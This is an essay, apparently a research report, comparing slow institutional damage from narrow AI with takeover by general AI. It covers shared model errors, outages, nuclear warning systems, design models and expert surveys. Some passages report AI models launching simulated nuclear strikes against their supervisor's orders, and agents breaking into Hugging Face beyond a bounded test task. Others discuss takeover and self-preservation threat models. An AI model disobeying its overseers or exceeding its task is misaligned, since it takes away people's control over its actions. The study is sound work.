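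Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real CVs, in which each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of the models' agreement is reasonable, because some applicants are unsuitable. The number of jobs also stays the same, so the applicants the models favour benefit from a wider choice of offers.

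Asking several models to vote doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent judges would almost never all fail together. People share mistakes too, but less often: human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure, depending on the dataset.

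Other tasks give similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time, and a vote among 15 models was less accurate than the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three leading models' forecasting errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3, though that range comes from earlier research on different questions.

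The risk that every model fails at once can also be higher than comparisons between pairs of models suggest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. Every model failed on the same 17 problems (5.2 per cent), about two and a half times as many as expected from the correlations between pairs. Because the number is so small, a few mistakes in the answer key could change the result noticeably.

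Shared errors matter most when one AI system checks another. Suppose two checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of false claims that both accept as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two checkers each accept 10 per cent of false claims and their errors are independent, 1 per cent of false claims get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 4.2 per cent do. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3 per cent, while halving each checker's error rate instead reduces it to 2.0 per cent. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation by about 0.1 but barely changed how many false claims both models accepted. Choosing more accurate checkers may therefore help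 more than choosing less similar ones.

Shared errors can also feed back into training. Developers use language models to grade other models' answers and to supply the rewards in training. A grader that makes the same mistake as the model it grades will reward that mistake, so the next model may learn it more firmly. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrate weaker models because of shared errors, though they did not test what happens over repeated rounds of training.

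All these studies tested general language models, mostly on exam-style questions. Narrow tools can fail together simply because many organisations buy the same product or choose the same bad proxy, as US hospitals and insurers did when they used predicted costs to measure medical need. But when customers share a design, the manufacturer can fix a flaw for all of them with a single correction once somebody finds it.

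### The technology outages of November 2026

A recent failure unrelated to AI shows how coupling and feedback work. Microsoft's email service, Exchange, broke down on 12 November 2026 and took almost 18 hours to return to normal, according to Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026).

CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe* lists three conditions that Microsoft blamed for the outage. The servers had a hidden software defect. About 15 hours earlier, Microsoft had moved Teams traffic onto equipment that Exchange also used. Maintenance had also taken nearly 14 per cent of the capacity out of service. When some servers stopped responding, an automatic safeguard sent their traffic to servers that still worked. The extra load exposed the same defect in those servers, and more than 80 per cent of the affected group eventually failed.

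Users' devices then made recovery harder by repeatedly trying to reconnect. Connection attempts rose to as much as 68 per cent above normal, while connections that carried a reply fell to about 27 per cent of the usual level. The extra attempts risked overwhelming servers again as they came back. Engineers call this a metastable failure, an outage that sustains itself after its original cause has gone.

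Several other large systems failed within days. On 13 November a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide halt in 25 years. Faults disrupted JPMorgan Chase on 16 November and Apple on 17 November. Also on 17 November, the National Security Agency lost an internal network that carries classified information.

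This week's tech outages do not show that failures are starting to compound. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press story, that the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft specifically ruled out AI as the cause of its outage.

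The timing may have been a coincidence. *'The whole internet screams at once'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Downdetector, a site where people report outages, received 6.4 million US reports in seven days, four times the usual number. The site counts an outage as large if one company draws more than 50,000 US reports in a day. This happens slightly more than once a week on average, and it happened four times that week. Even if large outages were unrelated, a week with four or more would occur about once or twice a year. The past year had at least three such weeks, which hints at some clustering but is weak evidence of a common cause. Apart from the pandemic years, outages in Downdetector's US and British data have become less common since about 2022.

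AI played an indirect part in at least one of the failures. It had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations hurried to patch them. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some NSA systems had not restarted properly after this patching. Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, lists nine incidents from that week and notes that reports explicitly tied only the NSA's to patching, although bank executives and the NSA had reportedly told Congress that patching explained the outages more generally.

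In the NSA's case, the repair caused the fault. If AI keeps finding flaws faster than engineers can safely correct them, such faults may become more common. But leaving the flaws in place would have exposed the same systems to attackers, so a few failed updates are poor evidence that repair does more harm than good.

### Why damage to repair matters most

A small model with invented numbers illustrates why a society should worry most about harm to its repairers. Let C be an institution's capacity, from 0 (it can't do its job at all) to 1 (it works perfectly). Let r be the repair rate and h the steady harm that AI does each year.

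Suppose first that repair does not depend on capacity, as when a healthy outside body does the repairing:

dC/dt = r(1 − C) − h.

The more damage there is, the more gets repaired. Capacity settles where repair equals harm, at 1 − h/r.

Now suppose the institution has to repair itself, so that repair requires both some damage to fix and enough working capacity to fix it:

dC/dt = rC(1 − C) − h.

Repair is now greatest when capacity is 0.5, where it equals r/4. If h is larger than r/4, harm exceeds repair at every level of capacity, so the decline cannot stop at a stable level. The table uses a repair rate of 0.2.

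| Steady harm | Capacity if repair is independent | Capacity if repair depends on capacity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One harm of 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Two harms of 0.03 each | 0.70 | Falls to 0 |

After one harm, the two institutions look so similar that an inspector could easily mistake one for the other. A second harm of the same size reduces the first institution's capacity by another 0.15 but destroys the second institution. Destroying the first would take seven such harms.

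Capacity takes about 47 years to collapse from 0.82 to zero. The decline slows to a third of its original speed as capacity approaches 0.5, because repair is strongest there, and then speeds up again. Someone who saw only the slowdown might think the institution was recovering.

Removing the second harm within roughly the first 43 years would still save the institution. After that, its capacity is below 0.18, and the original harm alone is enough to destroy it.

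The second equation also fits the idea that slow erosion leaves an institution vulnerable to sudden collapse. If the steady harm rises from 0.03 to 0.045, capacity falls only from 0.82 to 0.66, but the largest sudden loss from which the institution could recover falls by about half, from 0.63 to 0.32. A blackout or pandemic that it would once have survived could now destroy it. Under the first equation, the institution eventually recovers from a single shock of any size.

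In this model, correlated failure, tight coupling and feedback raise h or suddenly lower C. How dangerous they are depends on the form of the repair term. Extra harm causes a proportionate loss if repair does not depend on capacity, but can cause a collapse if it does.

The model treats an institution's capacity as a single number, which it isn't really, and nobody has measured r or h for a court or a newspaper. The model also assumes that an institution with no capacity can't repair itself, which makes collapse permanent. In reality, people can found a new institution. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against calling a loss permanent just because recovery hasn't happened by some arbitrary date, since a claim of irreversible loss has to explain why no realistic route to recovery remains.

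They also note that the same institutions may be needed both to prevent a catastrophe and to recover from one. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent and the chance of never recovering from it is also 10 per cent, the risk of a permanent loss by this route is 1 per cent. If damaged institutions raised both chances to 15 per cent, the risk would more than double, to 2.25 per cent.

### Would people resist?

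In August 2026 Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argued that gradual scenarios leave out much of what people do when technology harms them. Jedlička mainly criticises Kasirzadeh's perfect storm scenario and the account of gradual disempowerment by Kulveit and colleagues, objecting that both include feedback that reinforces the danger but none that restrains it, so that in them society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition.

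History gives reasons to expect workers to oppose AI that threatens their jobs. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks today's threatened workers may be better able to organise than past workers because many are highly skilled. Countries also differ in their laws and worker protections, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

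People may even act before the harm arrives. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause a run that makes it fail. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could provoke a reaction strong enough to change or stop its development. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

Jedlička acknowledges that a government may suppress a revolt and become more entrenched, and that the Luddites and similar movements often had only a short-lived direct effect. Societies have often corrected themselves, but taking comfort from this risks survivorship bias, because the historical record favours societies that lasted.

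If societies behave as in the first equation, Jedlička's criticism is very strong. Repair automatically increases as damage grows, so an account in which every harm feeds the next leaves out the most important process. Reform would help further by reducing h.

Under the second equation, resistance still helps if it comes early enough. If a strike or a new law cuts the two harms from 0.06 to 0.045, capacity can settle at 0.66, provided it has not already fallen below 0.34. Capacity takes about 35 years to fall that far, and the same reform would fail after that. Strikes and laws also depend on unions, courts and parliaments, which may themselves be in decline.

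Resistance can also come from people who don't depend on those institutions, such as volunteers or foreign journalists. The model can include them by adding a constant, a, to the repair term:

dC/dt = (a + rC)(1 − C) − h.

If a is 0.03, the two harms that previously caused a collapse leave capacity at 0.6. A fairly small amount of outside help can therefore prevent a collapse, but it has to continue year after year, and a brief riot does not last that long. Conflict can also do damage. In a society with one harm of 0.03 and no outside help, a lasting conflict that added another 0.03 would cause a collapse.

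Jedlička's criticism is less decisive against Kulveit and colleagues, because they explain why resistance would fail. They expect AI to weaken the strikes, votes and refusals to obey that people have relied on, and Jedlička notes their assumption that AI-assisted security forces could hold off a revolution. Their argument is close to the second equation. The dispute is partly about whether people's power to repair society would decline along with its institutions.

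The evidence so far mostly resembles the first equation. Mark Giles, research director at Downdetector's parent company, told Gioino that banking goes through a cycle in which a company spends too little on reliability, outages increase, customers complain, and the company invests until outages fall. Customers can complain no matter how badly the bank is working. In the welfare scandals, too, much of the correction came from outside the agencies at fault, through courts, journalists and parliamentary inquiries, though it took years.

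Those outside bodies were still working, however, so the cases can't show what would happen if AI had damaged them as well. There were some signs of this danger in Robodebt, where an official misled the Ombudsman investigating the scheme in 2017 and it continued until November 2019. A better test would compare how quickly places with strong and weak courts and local newspapers correct faulty automated decisions. If correction became much slower as those bodies declined, the second equation would be the better guide.

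## Can a narrow system cause a catastrophe directly?

Weakened institutions decline over years, which gives people some time to repair them. A narrow system connected to a very dangerous weapon might leave them only minutes to respond. It could do great harm without general intelligence because the weapon supplies the destructive power. The most plausible cases involve nuclear warning software, mainly through error, and models that design molecules, mainly through misuse. Neither has caused a catastrophe so far.

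### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. Tension was high, with the United States about to deploy new nuclear-capable missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Three weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

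Alarm bells rang and a screen turned red. The computer reported one American missile launch, then four more. Petrov's orders, according to RFE/RL, were to pass the warning up the chain of command, but he told his superiors it was a false alarm.

Petrov had several reasons, according to Physics Today. He expected a real American attack to begin with a barrage, not five missiles. He distrusted the satellite system. Ground-based radar, which was more reliable but would take some minutes to pick up incoming missiles, showed nothing unusual. The satellites had actually detected sunlight reflected from cloud tops, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77*. Petrov's superiors later reprimanded him for not filling in his logbook properly.

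Popular accounts probably exaggerate Petrov's role, often crediting him alone with preventing a nuclear war. At least three levels of command stood between his bunker and a decision to launch, and officers at any of them could have recognised that the alarm was false. Even if they had all believed it, the leadership would probably have issued only a preliminary command, with no launch until sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

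The false alarm was an ordinary error. The software was designed to detect the right thing, missile launches, but it mistook sunlight for a rocket. A more capable system would have been less likely to make that mistake, so better technology should reduce this kind of danger, as long as people don't come to trust it too much.

### What AI changes about speed and trust

Armed forces already use AI to sort the information that reaches commanders. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a Pentagon plan to link sensors and commanders across all US forces, with AI interpreting the incoming data. The plan includes connecting nuclear command systems to this network.

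Faster analysis could make war less likely if leaders use the time it saves to think. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, worries that it will instead speed up the whole operation. A president with little time might then receive a list of counterattacks chosen by an algorithm. Kimball also warns of automation bias, the tendency of people under stress to trust a computer over their own judgement.

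A better warning system could increase the danger. Suppose, for example, that the chance of a real attack on any night is 1 in 100,000, and that an old and a new system would both always detect one. The new system gives a tenth as many false alarms, but officers trust it much more.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 1 night in 10,000 (every 27 years) | 1 night in 100,000 (every 274 years) |
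| Chance that an alarm is real | 9% | 50% |
| Chance that officers believe a false alarm | 1% | 20% |
| Nights on which they believe a false alarm | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in 1,000,000 |

Officers have good reason to trust the new system more, but the risk that they will believe a false alarm doubles. The new system would be safer only if the 20 per cent figure were below 10 per cent.

The risk also depends on whether officers can check an alarm against another source. Petrov could compare the satellite data with the radar data. If software merges both into a single assessment, an officer may never learn that they conflict. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, has warned that such merged assessments may give leaders "false confidence" in their information.

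A human decision-maker is a weak safeguard without the time or independent evidence to check a system's output. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the software of an American Patriot air-defence battery wrongly classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen.

Misalignment could cause a different kind of accident. Suppose an army trains a planning tool to disable as many enemy air defences as possible in a conventional war. The tool recommends bombing a command centre that also controls nuclear missiles, because its objective includes no penalty for escalation. The enemy mistakes the strike for the start of a nuclear attack. Improving the tool's skill at this task would not help, because it would only get better at finding such centres. Kimball calls the underlying problem entanglement, and it grows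 as countries connect their nuclear and conventional systems.

There is no public record of a narrow military tool going wrong in this way. The closest evidence comes from general models in simulated crises. Fujimoto and Benz summarise a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders. All tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In a 2025 study of 12 later models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. These models are now old, and a simulation in which a model can choose to launch is a poor guide to how software that only classifies satellite images would behave.

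Misuse is possible too, for example if an enemy feeds false data to a warning system. Some of the danger is structural, as in the earlier scenario where submarine-tracking software prompts a first strike.

### What governments have agreed about human control

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists similar commitments by Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Israel and North Korea, the other nuclear-armed states, are not on the list.

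The commitments are less precise than they sound. Under a Pentagon definition from 2012, a human is "in the loop" if a person must select and authorise a weapon's targets, and "on the loop" if a person can only step in to stop it. Nuclear-armed states have not agreed on common definitions, or on what AI may do before a human decides. Russia opposes putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define it.

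Attempts to turn the principle into a shared rule have mostly failed. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice. The United Nations reports that the Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain and France, although all four had endorsed human control. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

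In May 2026 the five-yearly conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty considered similar language. Sethi and Samudra (2026) report that the language had unusually broad support at first, but negotiators dropped it from the final draft, and the conference then ended without agreeing on any text.

The United States and China have since made some progress. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that in September the two countries agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and to work on crisis communications between their armed forces. According to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi agreed in November that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as referring both to "any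 military decisions" and to "major" operations, so it is unclear whether the agreement covers smaller attacks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Arab News, 2026) reports that UN talks on autonomous conventional weapons ended in November without setting firm limits, partly because of Russian opposition. The talks are meant to produce rules by 2028.

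A ban on AI launching nuclear weapons would be valuable, but it would not have solved Petrov's problem, because his computer couldn't launch anything. A US Senate committee's draft defence bill has the same gap. It would prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon but not from helping to choose nuclear targets, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Kimball proposes going further by keeping AI out of nuclear targeting, physically separating warning software from launch systems, and having governments abandon plans for prompt retaliation. The last proposal deals most directly with speed, because leaders who don't plan to retaliate within minutes can wait for better evidence.

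### Biological and chemical design models

Scientists use specialised AI models to predict how molecules behave and to propose new ones, such as drugs and vaccines. Similar models might also help someone design a more dangerous toxin or pathogen. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues reported that software they normally used to find safe medicines could propose thousands of highly toxic molecules within hours, including known chemical weapons. The researchers did not make any of the molecules.

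That software did what its users asked, so it was not misaligned. A model in this field could be misaligned if, for example, it scored drugs only by how well they attack a disease, since it might then favour one that damages the liver. But laboratory tests and clinical trials exist to catch such problems, and a drug chosen because of an ordinary prediction error would usually face the same checks. Someone who wants to cause harm can avoid those checks, which is why most of the danger from design models comes from misuse.

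Design is also only one part of making a weapon. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a March 2025 report by the US National Academies, concluded that available models could help design simple structures such as toxins but could not design a new virus from scratch. It named the lack of suitable data as a major limit and noted that someone would still have to physically make and test any design.

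The first of those judgements soon needed qualifying. In September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University announced that they had used AI to design complete, working viruses that infect bacteria. Such viruses don't infect people and are much simpler than most that do, but the result showed that AI could design a whole viral genome.

In an assessment published in early 2026, Bengio and colleagues were more worried about safeguards. They cited a survey of 375 biological AI tools that found safeguards in only 3 per cent. They also reported that several companies had added protections to their general models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. They considered it hard to judge how much the difficulty of obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work still protected people.

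A design model therefore can't cause a catastrophe alone the way a false nuclear alarm conceivably could. Someone with a motive, a laboratory and considerable skill would have to use it. General AI might supply some of that skill by explaining a specialised tool's results or running the tool for its user, so the combination could be more dangerous than either part.

### Drexler's services and Aguirre's tools

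If narrow systems can be combined, they might also provide the benefits that people expect from a general agent. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, proposed this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and called the result "comprehensive AI services". Each service does a bounded task, and together they could cover almost everything people want done, including developing new services.

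If an engineer were planning a bridge, for example, one service might draft designs, another test their strength and a third estimate their cost. The engineer would then choose between the results. No service would need a lasting goal of its own, so none would have much reason to resist being switched off. Separate services could also speed up AI research without any one system rewriting itself. Drexler did not consider this arrangement automatically safe. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite the same work for its account of how a large number of interacting services could lead to catastrophe.

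Drexler's argument was partly a forecast, while Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, made a policy proposal in "Keep the Future Human" (2025). Aguirre thinks the danger lies in combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold is very capable but narrow and not autonomous, and a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. His proposal would let developers keep building such tools, with stricter rules for more powerful ones, but not systems that are strong in all three.

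Aguirre proposes enforcing this with a legal limit of 10²⁷ calculations for training a model and 10²⁰ per second for running it. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would also be strictly liable for harm, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness.

### Would the line between tools and agents hold?

Users can turn tools into an agent fairly easily. A short program could get the next step from a planning tool, send it to a coding tool, run the code, return the result to the planner and repeat. Although each part does one job, the combined system can pursue a goal for days without anyone approving a step. Drexler argues that people decide how to connect services and can give the combined system a fixed budget, a limited task and points at which a person must choose. Aguirre would apply the rules to the assembled system, so splitting an agent into parts would not exempt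 it. Both approaches depend on someone noticing that users have built such a system.

Commercial pressure is harder to answer. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argued that agents would beat tools because customers prefer a finished job to advice, and because a system that chooses its own actions can learn more from them. Drexler replies that bounded services can deliver the finished job, and that customers gain little from a system with open-ended goals. Aguirre accepts that companies have strong reasons to build general agents, but argues that liability would make them pay for risks they now impose on everyone else. He also thinks a government gains nothing from beating other countries in a race to build something it can't control.

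Market trends have so far supported Branwen's prediction. General models that work as agents now do translation, coding and other jobs that developers once gave to specialised systems. One general model is often cheaper than dozens of separate tools, and knowledge from one task can help with another. Specialised systems such as AlphaFold are still useful in science, but they meet only a small part of customer demand.

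Drexler can fairly reply that a model with broad knowledge need not have broad aims. A company can use a general model to translate one contract, then end the session. The incidents of 2026 weaken this reply where agents do longer work. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also had a bounded task, which was to pass a test, and they went far outside it. A time limit on each agent did not help much when agents could leave their findings for other agents.

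Aguirre's limits have a different problem, because they use the number of calculations as a proxy for capability. If better methods made training ten times more efficient, a model trained with 10²⁷ calculations could match one that had previously needed 10²⁸. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, or rely on liability and safety rules based on what a system can do. They would also have to decide what to do about general agents that companies already sell, which is harder than preventing a product that nobody uses yet.

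## Which pathway is more probable?

On present evidence, takeover by general AI is the more likely route to an existential catastrophe, but slow damage is much more likely to cause serious harm. People who seem to disagree about which danger is greater are sometimes comparing different outcomes. No published expert survey found so far includes a question comparing narrow systems with general ones, so the ranking depends more on arguments than on measured opinion.

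### Serious harm and permanent harm

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that AI seriously damages institutions this century, and a 1 per cent chance that such damage becomes irreversible and ends in an existential catastrophe. The risk of existential catastrophe by this route is then 0.6 per cent. Suppose also that the risk of takeover is 5 per cent and that any takeover would be permanent.

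| Outcome | Slow damage | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm of some kind | 60% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 0.6% | 5% |

Slow damage is 12 times as likely as takeover to do serious harm, but takeover is about eight times as likely as slow damage to end in existential catastrophe. A minister planning next year's budget might reasonably care more about the first comparison, and someone worried about human extinction might care more about the second.

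The second row depends heavily on the 1 per cent estimate. If it were 8.3 per cent, the two pathways would be equally likely to end in existential catastrophe. The 1 per cent could be the product of three other guesses: a 20 per cent chance that damage builds up faster than people repair it, a 25 per cent chance that a shock then causes a collapse, and a 20 per cent chance that the survivors never rebuild. Doubling all three would give 8 per cent and raise the slow pathway's total to 4.8 per cent, almost the same as takeover's.

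Nobody has measured any of these three probabilities. It is hardest to argue that the last is high, because accounts of slow collapse explain why a society might fall apart better than why it would never recover. But takeover also requires several things to go wrong, so both pathways need equally close examination. Listing every obstacle to slow collapse while simply guessing a figure for takeover may make takeover look too likely.

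The estimates also need to cover the same period, because slow erosion has little time to occur by 2035 but plenty by 2126.

Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit either column well. It is slow, but it needs general AI, and it could be permanent without any collapse. Someone who counts it as slow damage may have good reason to raise the 1 per cent figure, but the higher figure would not be evidence that benefit-scoring tools or news feeds are more dangerous.

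### How researchers divided the risk in 2020

The best-known attempt to compare pathways is the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, and then to say how likely each of five scenarios was to be the cause. Seventy-five researchers replied.

| Scenario | What happens | Closest category here |
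|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Takeover |
| "What failure looks like", part two | Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and they eventually take control | Takeover |
| "What failure looks like", part one | AI pursues goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence over the future | Gradual disempowerment |
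| War | Developments in AI make a war between humans worse | AI as a risk factor |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe | Misuse |

The median answer for each scenario was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, except for "Other scenarios", which had a median of 20 per cent. The medians don't add up to 100 per cent because each was calculated separately.

The researchers disagreed strongly despite these similar medians. For the superintelligence scenario, a quarter of them answered 5 per cent or less and a quarter answered 20 per cent or more. Every scenario received an estimate of 70 per cent or more from at least one researcher. The researchers also had little confidence in their answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as people are about a fair die).

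The survey shows how researchers divided up the risk of an AI catastrophe, but not how large they thought the total risk was. If two people both assign 12 per cent of the risk to part one of "What failure looks like", it contributes 1.2 percentage points for the one who puts the total at 10 per cent and 6 points for the one who puts it at 50 per cent.

The five scenarios did not include slow damage from narrow tools. Some of it could come under war, if feeds or military software made a conflict worse, and some under "other scenarios". Respondents described a few of these in comments, but most had no public write-up at the time. The 20 per cent therefore doesn't show support for the accumulative pathway.

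The definition of an AI catastrophe also caused trouble, because it covered any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by making different decisions about AI. A reader commented below the results that this would include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AI could have prevented if anyone had built it. The survey's organisers had meant to include such cases, but one respondent remembered being unsure about them.

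The survey is useful as a record of opinion before ChatGPT. Even then, 69 per cent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since joining the field. They may have come to expect other disasters to happen first, without deciding that a sudden takeover was implausible. Respondents still gave a median of 50 per cent to the superintelligence scenario and both parts of "What failure looks like" combined.

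### What newer surveys measure

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports the views of 111 AI experts. "P(doom)" is shorthand for an estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Field found two clusters of belief. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool, think warnings of catastrophe are overstated and expect to be able to turn off a misbehaving system. People in the second see future AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

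The experts were divided on these points. About 51 per cent agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, while 35 per cent agreed that people could always turn off AI that behaved badly. But 77 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who doubted the more alarming claims.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. For example, 63 per cent of the experts had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, and those who knew more about it were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was weak, at −0.23, and worry could lead to familiarity instead, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and those interested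 in safety may have been more willing to reply.

The two clusters don't correspond to fast and slow pathways. Someone can regard AI as a controllable tool and still expect it to wreck institutions, because people can choose to keep using a harmful tool. Officials could have switched Robodebt off at any time, but it ran for years. When asked for the top misconception about catastrophic AI risk, one of Field's respondents named the belief that it comes from rogue AI rather than from slow, accumulating structural harms such as false news and growing inequality. This is the accumulative view, but Field's survey did not ask how many others shared it.

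In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of GPT-4-era interviews with AI safety experts, the most common account of an existential disaster was takeover by unaligned AI. Some experts instead emphasised extreme inequality, gradual disempowerment or the collapse of institutions. People who fear takeover are more likely than most to enter AI safety, so that account's popularity among these experts is weak evidence that takeover is the most likely pathway.

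A larger study, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, deals more directly with the harms that narrow tools cause. Researchers asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk between 2025 and 2030. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic results if companies and governments added no new protections. They expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competitive pressure, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information.

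"Catastrophic" has a much lower threshold here than in the debate about extinction. A risk qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage or a very large intangible harm, such as the collapse of democratic norms. $100 billion is about 0.1% of annual world output. A risk can therefore score high in this study and still have a very low chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The 24 risks also overlap, so adding their probabilities would count some disasters more than once.

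The study's categories describe kinds of harm rather than kinds of system, and both a feed ranker and a general chatbot can spread false information. The experts' concern about false information supports the idea that slow damage to politics deserves attention, but it can't show how much they would blame narrow tools.

Even if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions, the experts gave five risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. False information was not among them, which suggests that the experts thought such precautions could reduce it. But the five included inequality and concentration of power, which also develop slowly, so the experts did not treat every slow harm as easy to correct.

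Estimates of P(doom) are even less help in comparing the pathways. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists figures from 0 per cent for Yann LeCun, through about 50 per cent for Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, to almost 100 per cent for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. The figures come from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, and the paper makes no prediction of its own. The large survey of AI researchers criticised by Scientific American combined extinction with severe and permanent disempowerment in one question, so someone worried about sudden takeover and someone worried about gradual disempowerment could have given the same answer.

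Koçak and colleagues drew arguments from podcast interviews with LeCun and Yampolskiy that help to explain the gap between the two men's estimates. LeCun argues that people have always found countermeasures to new technology, and that AI breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares controlling a superintelligence to keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more. Averaging their estimates would give a figure close to 50 per cent, which neither of them believes.

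LeCun's argument also applies to slow damage. If people reliably find countermeasures, they should be able to repair harm from feeds and scoring tools too. Yampolskiy's argument applies mainly to takeover, since a society can usually survive a bug in its welfare software.

A better survey would ask each expert how likely abrupt and gradual catastrophes are from narrow systems and from general systems, giving four probabilities over the same period. It would ask separately about lasting institutional damage, and let experts say that a catastrophe would need both kinds of system. The answers would still be opinions, but they would address the question in dispute.

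### How much time narrow harms have

The slow damage done by narrow AI tools would take time to cause a collapse. If very capable general AI arrives soon, it could cause a catastrophe, help people repair their institutions or replace many of today's narrow tools before that point. If it arrives late, the damage could build up for decades.

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

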